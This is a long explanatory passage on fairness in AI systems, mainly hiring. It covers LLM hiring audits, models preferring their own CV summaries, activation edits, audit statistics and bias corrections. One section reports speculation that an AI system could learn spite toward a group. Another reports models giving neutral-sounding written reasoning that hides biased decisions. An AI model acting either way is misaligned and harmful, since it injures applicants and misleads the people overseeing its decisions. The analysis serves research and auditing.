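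The last row of the table shows the best result, but achieving it requires information about which group a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that chatbots with user accounts already have some of this information, such as custom instructions. Their method learns to vary its answers by group. Developers name the groups in advance, and the groups can overlap. With enough data, the method guarantees that none of these groups does much worse than the distortion limit allows, measured against the best single policy for that group.

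In a test on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction it could have had from its own best policy, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

The guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody thought to name. It also requires much more data for small groups. Developers need roughly 40 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 40%. Separate answers only work when one person's answer doesn't limit another's. A chatbot can tell one student about grants and another about scholarships, but an employer can't give one vacancy to two candidates.

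### Whether a system could learn hostility

In all these examples, people lose out because the objective gives them too little weight. More disturbingly, a system could learn to treat harming them as a goal in itself. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. The definition includes spite towards a particular group.

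They suggest that a system could learn spite from people. A system that learns by imitation might pick it up from someone who often retaliates even when it leaves them worse off, and raters might favour hostile answers. They say that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans but that hostility to outsiders is more widespread. Spite could also arise without human feedback, they say, for example when training rewards agents for beating one another, since harming a rival then improves an agent's rank. They suggest precautions such as filtering training data and telling the people who give demonstrations how to handle conflicts.

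The idea that human feedback could produce a spiteful system is speculation about future systems, and Macé and colleagues offer no experiment in which it did. They say they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a system whose goals have already gone wrong. Reward models can favour stereotypes, which is evidence of learned prejudice, but scoring a demeaning answer highly is not the same as having a motive to harm anyone. The definition of spite suggests testing whether a system will sometimes give up some of its own reward to hurt members of a group, which a merely indifferent system has no reason to do. If it did, researchers would still have to rule out ordinary errors and justified punishment.

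### Chatbots as recruiters

A chatbot that an employer uses to screen applicants learned from people who were rating answers, not hiring anyone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in their names. The applications were for 6,006 real entry-level job postings, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender.

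The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured names associated with white people or men, and a negative gap means it favoured names associated with Black people or women.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
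| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model in the audit that significantly favoured white or male names. Its race gap was larger than the 1.6 points that economists found in a field experiment with large American employers. The later models had either no clear gap or the opposite one. The largest opposite gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods caused the reversal, but the audit included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation.

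The gaps can be much larger in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started with tests in which models showed little bias after being told not to discriminate. It then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias. A college affiliation could also produce a gap on an otherwise anonymous CV.

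Other audits conflict on which groups models disadvantage. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. In India, one study found that models shortlisted applicants from dominant castes more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scoring in favour of women as widespread, but cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions when it evaluated candidates.

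Differences in jobs, prompts and models could explain some of this disagreement, and some of it may be noise. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which ties and the order of candidates affected results about as much as demographic differences did. An employer can't infer from any of these figures how its own system behaves.

Audits limited to race and gender can also miss bias against other groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) studied 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. It linked both effects to the training meant to align models with human preferences.

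### Applications written by the same model

A group of applicants can also lose out without sharing a protected characteristic. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's, picking the one it judged stronger without seeing the rest of the CV.

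After accounting for differences in writing quality, the main models still strongly preferred their own summaries to those written by people. The reported bias of 67% to 82% is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the person's, so a bias of 82% means the model chose its own 91% of the time. Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of other models, but GPT-4o did not do so consistently.

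In simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The simulations used short summaries, and a model that sees a full CV might give the summary less weight. Some of the preference may also reflect clearer writing, because measures of writing quality are imperfect.

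Xu and colleagues reduced the model's bias towards its own writing by 17% to 63% by telling it to ignore who wrote the text, or by having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. A company that checked only for racial and gender gaps would miss this bias.

### Editing a model's internal representation of race and gender

Instructions not to discriminate failed in realistic conditions, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They gave the models artificial examples that signalled different races or genders, then averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction along which the activations varied with race or gender. When a model screened a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that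 direction.

For example, if one group's average position is +3 and the other's is −1, every applicant is moved to +1. The model keeps the rest of its information about each applicant.

The edit reduced the measured gaps to below 2.5% in every case, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, although the researchers had found the direction using different examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by 1% to 3.7% for others. An employer needs access to a model's activations to make the edit, and companies that sell access to a chatbot don't usually provide it. An edit for race and gender also isn't designed to remove a penalty for disability.

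*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tried the same idea on models that recommend books and films, and it failed. After a gender direction was removed, the models' recommendations for men and women differed more than before. This doesn't contradict the hiring result, because the tasks, models and exact edits were different, but it does mean that developers have to measure the outputs again after every edit.

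Tests of a model's internals can also reveal information that ordinary audits miss. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied models whose decisions looked fair and found that they internally represented names associated with different races differently. When the researchers shifted the models' internal states along this difference, approvals turned into refusals. Shifts along differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an internal direction for expertise and showed that shifting models along it changed hiring rates. It concluded that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions a model represents.

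But these experiments deliberately strengthen a signal that may have little influence in normal use. As with a CV that reveals an applicant's sex, the presence of the information doesn't prove that the model relies on it. A better test is to remove the signal and count how many real decisions change.

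## Auditing a system for exclusion

Few auditors can open up a model and edit its activations. Most start with a system already in use and a list of the people it selected, and try to work out whom it shuts out. The following order suits most systems that choose between people:

1. Decide which decision to examine and whom it affects.
2. Compare selection rates between groups, one job or programme at a time.
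3. Test the scores against an outcome closer to the goal than the training label.
4. Submit paired applications that differ in a single attribute.
5. Look for people whom every organisation rejects.

### Whose chances to compare

In recruitment, an advert reaches some people, some of them apply, software screens the applicants and a manager hires a few. An auditor has to say which of these stages they are examining, because the screening can be fair even if hardly any women saw the advert.

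Equal selection rates can also hide exclusion when some people don't apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* mentions a firm that women know not to apply to. If 980 men and 20 women apply and the firm hires 10% of each, the rates match, but it hires 98 men and two women. Comparing its recruits with everyone who applies for similar jobs would expose the gap. The paper gives no general rule for choosing the comparison population, because the right choice depends on the task and where people will use the system.

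### Comparing selection rates

Suppose a system selects 120 of 400 applicants from group A and 36 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6. A *z*-test shows whether chance could easily explain the gap:

*z* = (*s*_A − *s*_B) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)]

Here *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants and *p* is the overall selection rate (156 of 600, or 26%). This gives *z* = 0.12/0.038, or about 3.2. If the system treated both groups alike, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

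American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. To count a result as adverse impact, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, require both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96. They exclude jobs with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

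The ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. If 20 people from each of two groups apply and everyone has the same 50% chance of being selected, one group's rate will still fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. The *z*-test can also miss a real gap. With 50 applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 18% give a *z* of only 1.4.

The four-fifths rule can be too lenient in large samples. Acceptance rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, but with 10,000 applicants in each group the gap is far too big to be due to chance, and 800 fewer people are accepted from the second group. The rule is also lenient when a system accepts almost everyone. If the system accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

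### How pooling hides exclusion

An employer or software supplier with many vacancies may report one selection rate for all of them. This can hide a serious gap in every job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Job Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 70 of 300 (23.3%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.94 |

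Job X is much easier to get, and most of group B applied for it. This raises group B's overall rate and almost cancels out the gap within each job. Pooling can also cause a false alarm. If both groups had a success rate of 50% for job X and 10% for job Y, but group A rather than group B mostly applied for X, the pooled ratio would be 0.64.

Testing each job separately avoids both mistakes but leaves smaller samples. Job X has a *z* of 3.4, but job Y has a *z* of only 1.2, so an auditor who looked at Y alone would find nothing conclusive. An auditor can address this by calculating the shortfall in each job and adding them together. Job X selected 110 of 300 people, so group B's 200 applicants should have had about 73 of those places, and they got 60. In job Y they should have had about nine and got six. The total shortfall is 16, and the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the jobs in this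 way, gives a *z* of about 3.5. But a shortfall in one job can cancel an excess in another, so an auditor needs the separate figures as well as the total.

### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found the same problem in real hiring. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

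Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. It recommends applicants whose play scores above 0.5. About 42% of applications aren't recommended, and Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because positions attract 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read.

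Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported pooled results that raised no concern. The new study's pooled figures agree. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper's summary ratio is 0.84, apparently because it averages over positions, but both ratios pass. The results for individual positions were different.

| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
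|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Applications sent to those positions | 115,317 (14.7%) | 39,986 (25.9%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 18.5% | 30.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 29,320 | 11,513 |

Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 136 positions would have been flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants.

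Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this. The one exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the pattern to a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The article gives 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but these are shares of applications, and the share of people affected was higher.

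The researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. One possible cause is the label, because the models learned to look for people who play like current staff. If those staff were mostly of one race, a model could pick up habits of play that have nothing to do with the job. Another possibility is that pymetrics balanced its models on people who differed from those who later applied. The paper tests neither explanation.

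The study covers one supplier and one unusual kind of test, and its data end before chatbots became common in recruitment. It also doesn't measure who would have done the jobs well or record whom the employers hired. The figures are strong evidence of unequal screening, but they can't show how many of the rejected applicants deserved a recommendation.

### Tests that trust the label

To find out who deserved selection, an auditor needs an outcome to compare with the scores. The label used to train the system is already available, but if it is flawed, it can hide exclusion, as it did with the 250 training places.

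Suppose a firm has 200 staff in each of two groups, and 100 in each are good at their jobs. Managers give good reviews to all 100 good workers in group A, only 75 of the 100 in group B, and no bad workers. A system that predicts reviews perfectly recommends promoting everyone with a good review.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those selected who have good reviews | 100% | 100% |
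| Share of those with good reviews whom the system selects | 100% | 100% |
| Share of good workers whom the system selects | 100% | 75% |
| Share of all staff whom the system selects | 50% | 37.5% |

The system is calibrated for reviews and predicts them without error, just as the care programme's software was roughly calibrated for cost. Only the last two rows show a problem, and in practice the auditor can't observe the third row.

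*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines when a second outcome can expose such a problem. The second outcome has to reflect the true outcome in the same way for both groups. In the promotion example, spot checks of finished work might meet this condition. Among the staff the system passed over, none of the 100 in group A are good workers, but 25 of the 125 in group B are, so group B's work should contain fewer mistakes on average.

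If people with the same score differ between groups on such an outcome, they also differ on the true one. But a noisy measure can hide a real difference, so failing the test is stronger evidence that the groups differ than passing it is that they don't.

When a model predicts its label less accurately for one group, developers commonly train a separate model for that group. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that this can introduce unfairness if the label is biased, because each model then learns the bias more precisely.

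### How wrong would the label have to be?

When no better outcome variable exists, an auditor can use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much errors in the label could change a fairness measure.

Another system selects, in each group, 80 of the 100 people with good reviews and 20 of the 100 with bad reviews. By this measure, it treats good workers in both groups equally. But if group A's reviews are right and some of group B's bad reviews went to good workers, the auditor doesn't know whether the system selected those workers. The auditor can then only give a range for the share of group B's good workers who were selected.

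| Good workers in group B with bad reviews | Lowest possible share of good workers selected | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% |
| 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 30 | 62% | 77% |

With ten wrong reviews, group B might be seven points behind group A or two points ahead. With more than 25 wrong reviews, group B is behind even in the most favourable case, because the system selected only 20 people with bad reviews. The auditor can ask managers or check a sample of work to find out whether 25 wrong reviews in 100 is plausible.

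*The Fragility of Fairness* automates this calculation. The analyst draws a causal diagram of how the data could be wrong and sets a limit on the error. A program then finds the highest and lowest values that a fairness measure could take. The method covers flawed labels, unrepresentative samples and the organisation's other policies, such as an interest rate that makes some borrowers more likely to default. It needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and predicted outcome, so an auditor can use it without seeing the system's inputs.

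All 14 standard datasets the researchers examined had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three. Realistic faults often produced ranges so wide that a fairness test was uninformative. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust to these faults, while comparisons of how often a prediction turned out to be right, known as predictive parity, were the least robust.

The selection rate stays at 50% for both groups no matter how many reviews in the table are wrong, because it isn't calculated from the reviews. This protects the measure from bad labels, but it also means that an auditor who finds unequal selection rates still has to establish whether the groups differed in some way that matters for the decision.

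### When fairness tests conflict

Even with a perfect label, a system generally can't pass every fairness test. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have the licence that a job requires, and the employer's software has to guess who has it. In both groups, it selects 80% of the people with a licence, and 80% of the people it selects have one. But it also selects 20% of the people without a licence in group A (10 of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 of 80).

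In group A, it selects 40 people with a licence and ten without. Ten of the 50 unlicensed applicants get through, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it selects 16 people with a licence and four without, so four of 80 get through, or 5%. An unlicensed applicant is four times as likely to get through in group A, and adjusting the software can't remove this difference without upsetting one of the two equalities. The general formula is

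false positive rate = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

where *t* is the share of qualified people whom the system selects, *v* is the share of selected people who are qualified, and *b* is the share of the whole group who are qualified. If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates have to differ too, unless the system never selects an unqualified person.

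Similarly, a score that is calibrated in both groups generally can't also have equal error rates across them, unless the groups have the same average outcome or the predictions are perfect. Mhasawade and colleagues note that even the best possible model for each group can fail an error-rate test when the groups' data differ.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure by the harm it detects. A loan applicant who would have repaid cares most about the chance of being wrongly refused. Calibration matters more for a score that doctors read as a probability, because a score of 30% should indicate the same risk for every patient.

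But the conflict between calibration and equal error rates may partly come from inaccurate labels. The true offence rate was 10% in both police districts, but the records showed 5% and 2.5%. An auditor who trusted the records would think that the two criteria were incompatible there, although the difference in recorded rates came from policing. It makes sense to check the labels before accepting the trade-off.

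### Sending pairs of applications

An auditor can send pairs of applications that differ only in one attribute, such as the applicant's name. The auditor doesn't need a label, because both applications in a pair have the same qualifications.

Only pairs that get different responses reveal anything. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce these results:

| Response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both get an interview | 180 |
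| Only the first name gets an interview | 35 |
| Only the second name gets an interview | 15 |
| Neither gets an interview | 770 |

The first name gets 215 interviews and the second gets 195, a gap of two percentage points. In 50 of the 1,000 pairs, only one name gets an interview, the first in 35 pairs and the second in 15. If the name made no difference, these 50 pairs would divide about evenly. The correct test therefore gives a *z* of (35 − 15)/√50, or about 2.8, which is strong evidence that the name matters. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 1,000 ignores the pairing and gives a *z* of only 1.1, which could easily be luck.

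The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies from October 2019 to April 2021. According to Bommasani and colleagues, this field experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is close to the 10.6% of positions with adverse impact in the pymetrics data, but the two figures measure different things. The experiment held qualifications equal and changed the name, while the pymetrics figure comes from comparing real applicants, who may differ in many ways.

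The method works only for attributes that the auditor can change on paper. It would be hard to use on pymetrics, because nobody can easily fake the gameplay of a Black applicant. It can also miss stand-in features. In the training example, changing a part-time employee's contract type would not change the score, because the system never receives the contract type. The auditor would have to change the shift code, and would need a reason to suspect it. Changing both at once would show that at least one of them affected the score, but not which one.

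### People whom everyone rejects

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, a person who applies to all ten has about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same system with the same cut-off, that chance is 50%. Auditing the employers one at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each employer's selection rate is the same in both.

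Researchers call the second situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday may be a real example. He says that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 positions.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect:

homogenisation = observed share who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were unrelated

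A value of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the example, ten employers that share a system have a value of 0.5/0.00098, or about 512.

The researchers tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. Models trained on the same records generally had more failures in common than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups of models had almost identical error rates. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the image experiments, models built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. The overlap in failures was also generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups can miss people whom every system fails.

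Commercial products also share failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets. On one dataset of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors were unrelated, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

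Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. An Amazon system corrected 303 errors, none of them on cases that its two competitors had also got wrong. But human judgement isn't always more varied. When Toups and colleagues looked at diagnoses of skin conditions, dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same cases more than the models did.

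The pymetrics data provide the first large-scale evidence from real hiring. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figure would be about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 20 people. Forty-two models screened applicants for more than one company.

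Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models. No one failed them all, and the least successful person still got recommendations from 52. But people can't apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to models that had screened similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

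Some of this overlap could be legitimate. A person who lacks a skill that every employer needs will fail every sound test, and those failures count as homogenisation when the overlap is compared with what unrelated decisions would produce. The researchers reanalysed the fictitious applications from the field experiment and found no more repeated rejection than would be expected by chance. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore come from employers sharing one supplier. But Kline and his co-authors deliberately made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, which weakens the comparison. Part of the overlap also comes from reusing each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result can count against someone for most of a year.

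### Whether a shared system leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the ten-employer example is misleading because it assumes that employers hire everyone above a fixed cut-off, and so hire more people in total when their systems differ. Real employers have limited vacancies. If ten employers with one vacancy each choose from 20 people, ten people get jobs and ten don't, whether or not the employers share a ranking, because under a shared ranking the second employer takes the runner-up.

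They also doubt that a shared system is more likely to exclude a whole social group. If each algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, though not necessarily the same one, sharing an algorithm would be worse, because a mixture might put different groups there. But if no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could never shut out a whole group, while a mixture could do so by accident, since someone whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up without a job. A shared system might also make discrimination easier to detect, because the results come from a single ranking.

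The argument about numbers holds where the number of places is fixed. It doesn't apply to a bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off, or to a benefits office that pays everyone who qualifies, because a shared mistake there reduces the number of people served. It also doesn't settle who bears the mistakes. When employers recruit repeatedly, unrelated errors fall on different people each time, but a shared system that never changes can keep passing over the same people. In reply to a related objection, Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm need not stay the same, because firms regularly experiment with the algorithms they use.

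They take more seriously the objection that a single system wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already studied two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own independent ranking or a more accurate shared one. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the shared ranking, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own.

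This can happen because the firm that hires second has to take the shared list's second choice. With its own ranking, it could often have hired its own first choice, who is better on average than a second choice when the two rankings disagree. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns the quality of the people hired. It doesn't address applicants being locked out of the market, which they mention as a further concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about quality. It calculates the greatest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

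Employers that buy from different suppliers may not get independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models often make the same mistakes and warns that this could systematically screen out some applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in these models to unequal rates of exclusion between groups in hiring.

An auditor can treat a high rate of repeated rejection as a reason to investigate. The auditor can then compare the people every system rejects with those who just pass, using an outcome that none of the systems was trained on. If the two groups do equally well on that outcome, the systems share a mistake.

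### Missing records and limited access

About 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no race on record, partly because some employers don't let the company ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they missed affected people and couldn't test positions with too few applicants of known race. They probably did undercount the total number of people harmed, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

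Adding up shortfalls across jobs makes it easier to detect exclusion of small groups. Suppose 40 jobs each have five applicants from a small group, and the system is expected to select an average of one of them per job. The shortfall at any single job would be too small to be convincing. But if the system selects only 25 of these applicants in total instead of the expected 40, *z* is about 2.7.

Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal more harm, but it also makes the four-fifths rule harder to interpret. Among Black women who stated both race and sex, 50.8% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. But each additional group makes it more likely that some group will have an unusually high selection rate, and the rule compares every other group's rate with the highest one.

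What an auditor can establish depends mostly on access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to apply | Whether changing one attribute changes the response | Whether software or a person made the difference |
| The ability to run chosen cases through the system | How each input affects the score, and whether one person fails many models | Who applies in practice |
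| Records of decisions, with groups and personal identifiers | Selection rates for each job, and repeated rejection | Whether the people rejected would have done well |
| Later outcomes as well | Whether equal scores mean equal outcomes, and how much label errors could matter | The outcomes of people whom nobody selected |
| The model itself | Which steps rely on a stand-in feature | Whether the goal was a good one |

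An outsider with no cooperation from the employer or supplier is limited to the first row. An employer can use its own records to get as far as the third row for its own jobs, but it can't tell whether the same people failed elsewhere. The Stanford researchers could follow people between employers only because the supplier held everyone's records and agreed to share them. They worry that their findings may make other suppliers less willing to share data, or to record applicants' race at all.

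## Correcting a system or withdrawing it

When an audit finds that a system excludes a group, the people responsible have to find out why before they change anything. A flawed label, a missing input and a real difference between groups can all produce the same gap in outcomes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Analysts can correct the data before training, the objective during training or the decision rule afterwards.

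### Reweighting the data

Reweighting keeps every label as it is but makes some people's records count for more in training. The standard method, by Kamiran and Calders, uses this formula:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

Suppose two groups have 200 members each, and the record marks 80 people in group A and 40 in group B as qualified. If the marks were unrelated to group, each group would have 60 marked people. Marked people therefore get a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 in group A and 60/40 = 1.5 in group B. After similar adjustments to the unmarked people, 30% of each group counts as qualified.

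This correction brings the two groups' selection rates closer together. It helps if the groups are equally qualified and the record missed more people in group B than in group A. If the record is accurate, the correction teaches the system to underrate group A.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured that second kind of harm in 3,000 rounds of simulation with accurate labels. In one scenario, 13.5% of a minority group had the outcome the model was predicting, such as an illness, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy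 hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction had worked.

The minority lost most because reweighting moves each group's predicted risk towards the overall average, which is always closer to the majority's. In this scenario, a minority patient's predicted risk drops from 50% to about 44%, below the cut-off for being flagged.

Ionescu and colleagues point out that the same correction could help if the labels were wrong. If doctors screen fewer minority mothers for postpartum depression, the record will show too few cases among them, and reweighting will raise their predicted risk towards the true level.

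### Constraints and separate cut-offs

During training, developers can add a penalty to the objective, so that the system minimises

prediction error + *λ* × gap between groups

A larger *λ* makes the system give up more accuracy to close the gap. Developers have to retrain the system to do this, and they often have to adapt the technique to the type of model. Setting a separate cut-off score for each group after training requires only the scores and a record of each person's group.

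Both methods can equalise several things, and each choice rests on an assumption.

| What is equalised | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of each group selected | The groups deserve equal shares |
| Share of qualified people selected | The record identifies qualified people equally well in both groups |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | The record is equally reliable for the people selected in both groups |

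Requiring that the people selected from each group succeed at the same rate can have perverse results. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, explains that the most profitable way to meet this requirement is sometimes to select a group's lowest scorers and reject its highest, which lowers that group's success rate to match the other group's.

### How a constraint can certify the harm

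Suppose 100 people in each group are qualified, but the record marks only 80 of them as qualified in group A and 40 in group B. A developer requires the system to select the same share of qualified people from each group, and it selects half of those marked in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 100 | 100 |
| Marked as qualified | 80 | 40 |
| Selected | 40 | 20 |
| Share of marked people selected | 50% | 50% |
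| Share of truly qualified people selected | 40% | 20% |

The system passes the test, although a qualified person in group B is half as likely to be selected as one in group A. The constraint also prevents the correction. To give qualified people in both groups a 40% chance, the system would have to select all 40 marked people in group B. Selection rates among those marked as qualified in the record would then be 50% in group A and 100% in group B, which looks like favouritism towards group B.

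Requiring equal selection rates would have exposed this problem, because that measure doesn't use the label. But it would also have meant selecting equal numbers from each group even if group B really had only 40 qualified people.

### Which corrections fail under which bias

Baumann reports simulations of college admissions and of loans that tested corrections against known biases. Because the researchers generated the data themselves, they could compare each decision with the true outcome.

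| Bias in the simulated data | Removing group membership | Equalising selection rates | Equalising the share of qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores reflect real differences in skill caused by past disadvantage | No effect | Works, but accuracy falls | Works, but widens some other gaps |
| Test scores understate one group's skill | Creates unfairness | Not needed | Not needed |
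| Repayment records understate one group's creditworthiness | Works | Works | Fails |

In the middle row, a model given an applicant's group can learn to correct for the misleading test score. Removing group membership takes away the information required for this correction.

In the bottom row, removing group membership worked because none of the remaining inputs revealed it, which is rarely true of real data. Equalising selection rates worked because the simulated bias lowered every score in one group by the same average amount. Baumann warns that equalising rates would work less well if the bias also depended on other characteristics.

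Developers can instead model how the record went wrong. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict the true label. They pass its prediction through a description of the bias and compare the result with the recorded label. In the earlier example, the record marks 80% of qualified people in group A and 40% in group B. If it marks 40% of group A's applicants with a certain kind of CV and 20% of group B's, the system can infer that half of these applicants in each group are qualified.

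The developers have to know the 80% and 40% figures, or estimate them from a small sample of people whose true labels are known as well as their recorded ones. If the system has to learn these figures along with everything else, many different combinations fit the record equally well.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Sometimes an organisation can reduce harm without losing accuracy. Suppose two models each make 40 mistakes about the same 200 applicants, including 20 rejections of qualified people. The first model wrongly rejects 16 people from group B and four from group A, while the second wrongly rejects ten from each. The second is a less discriminatory algorithm, because it serves the employer equally well and does less harm to group B.

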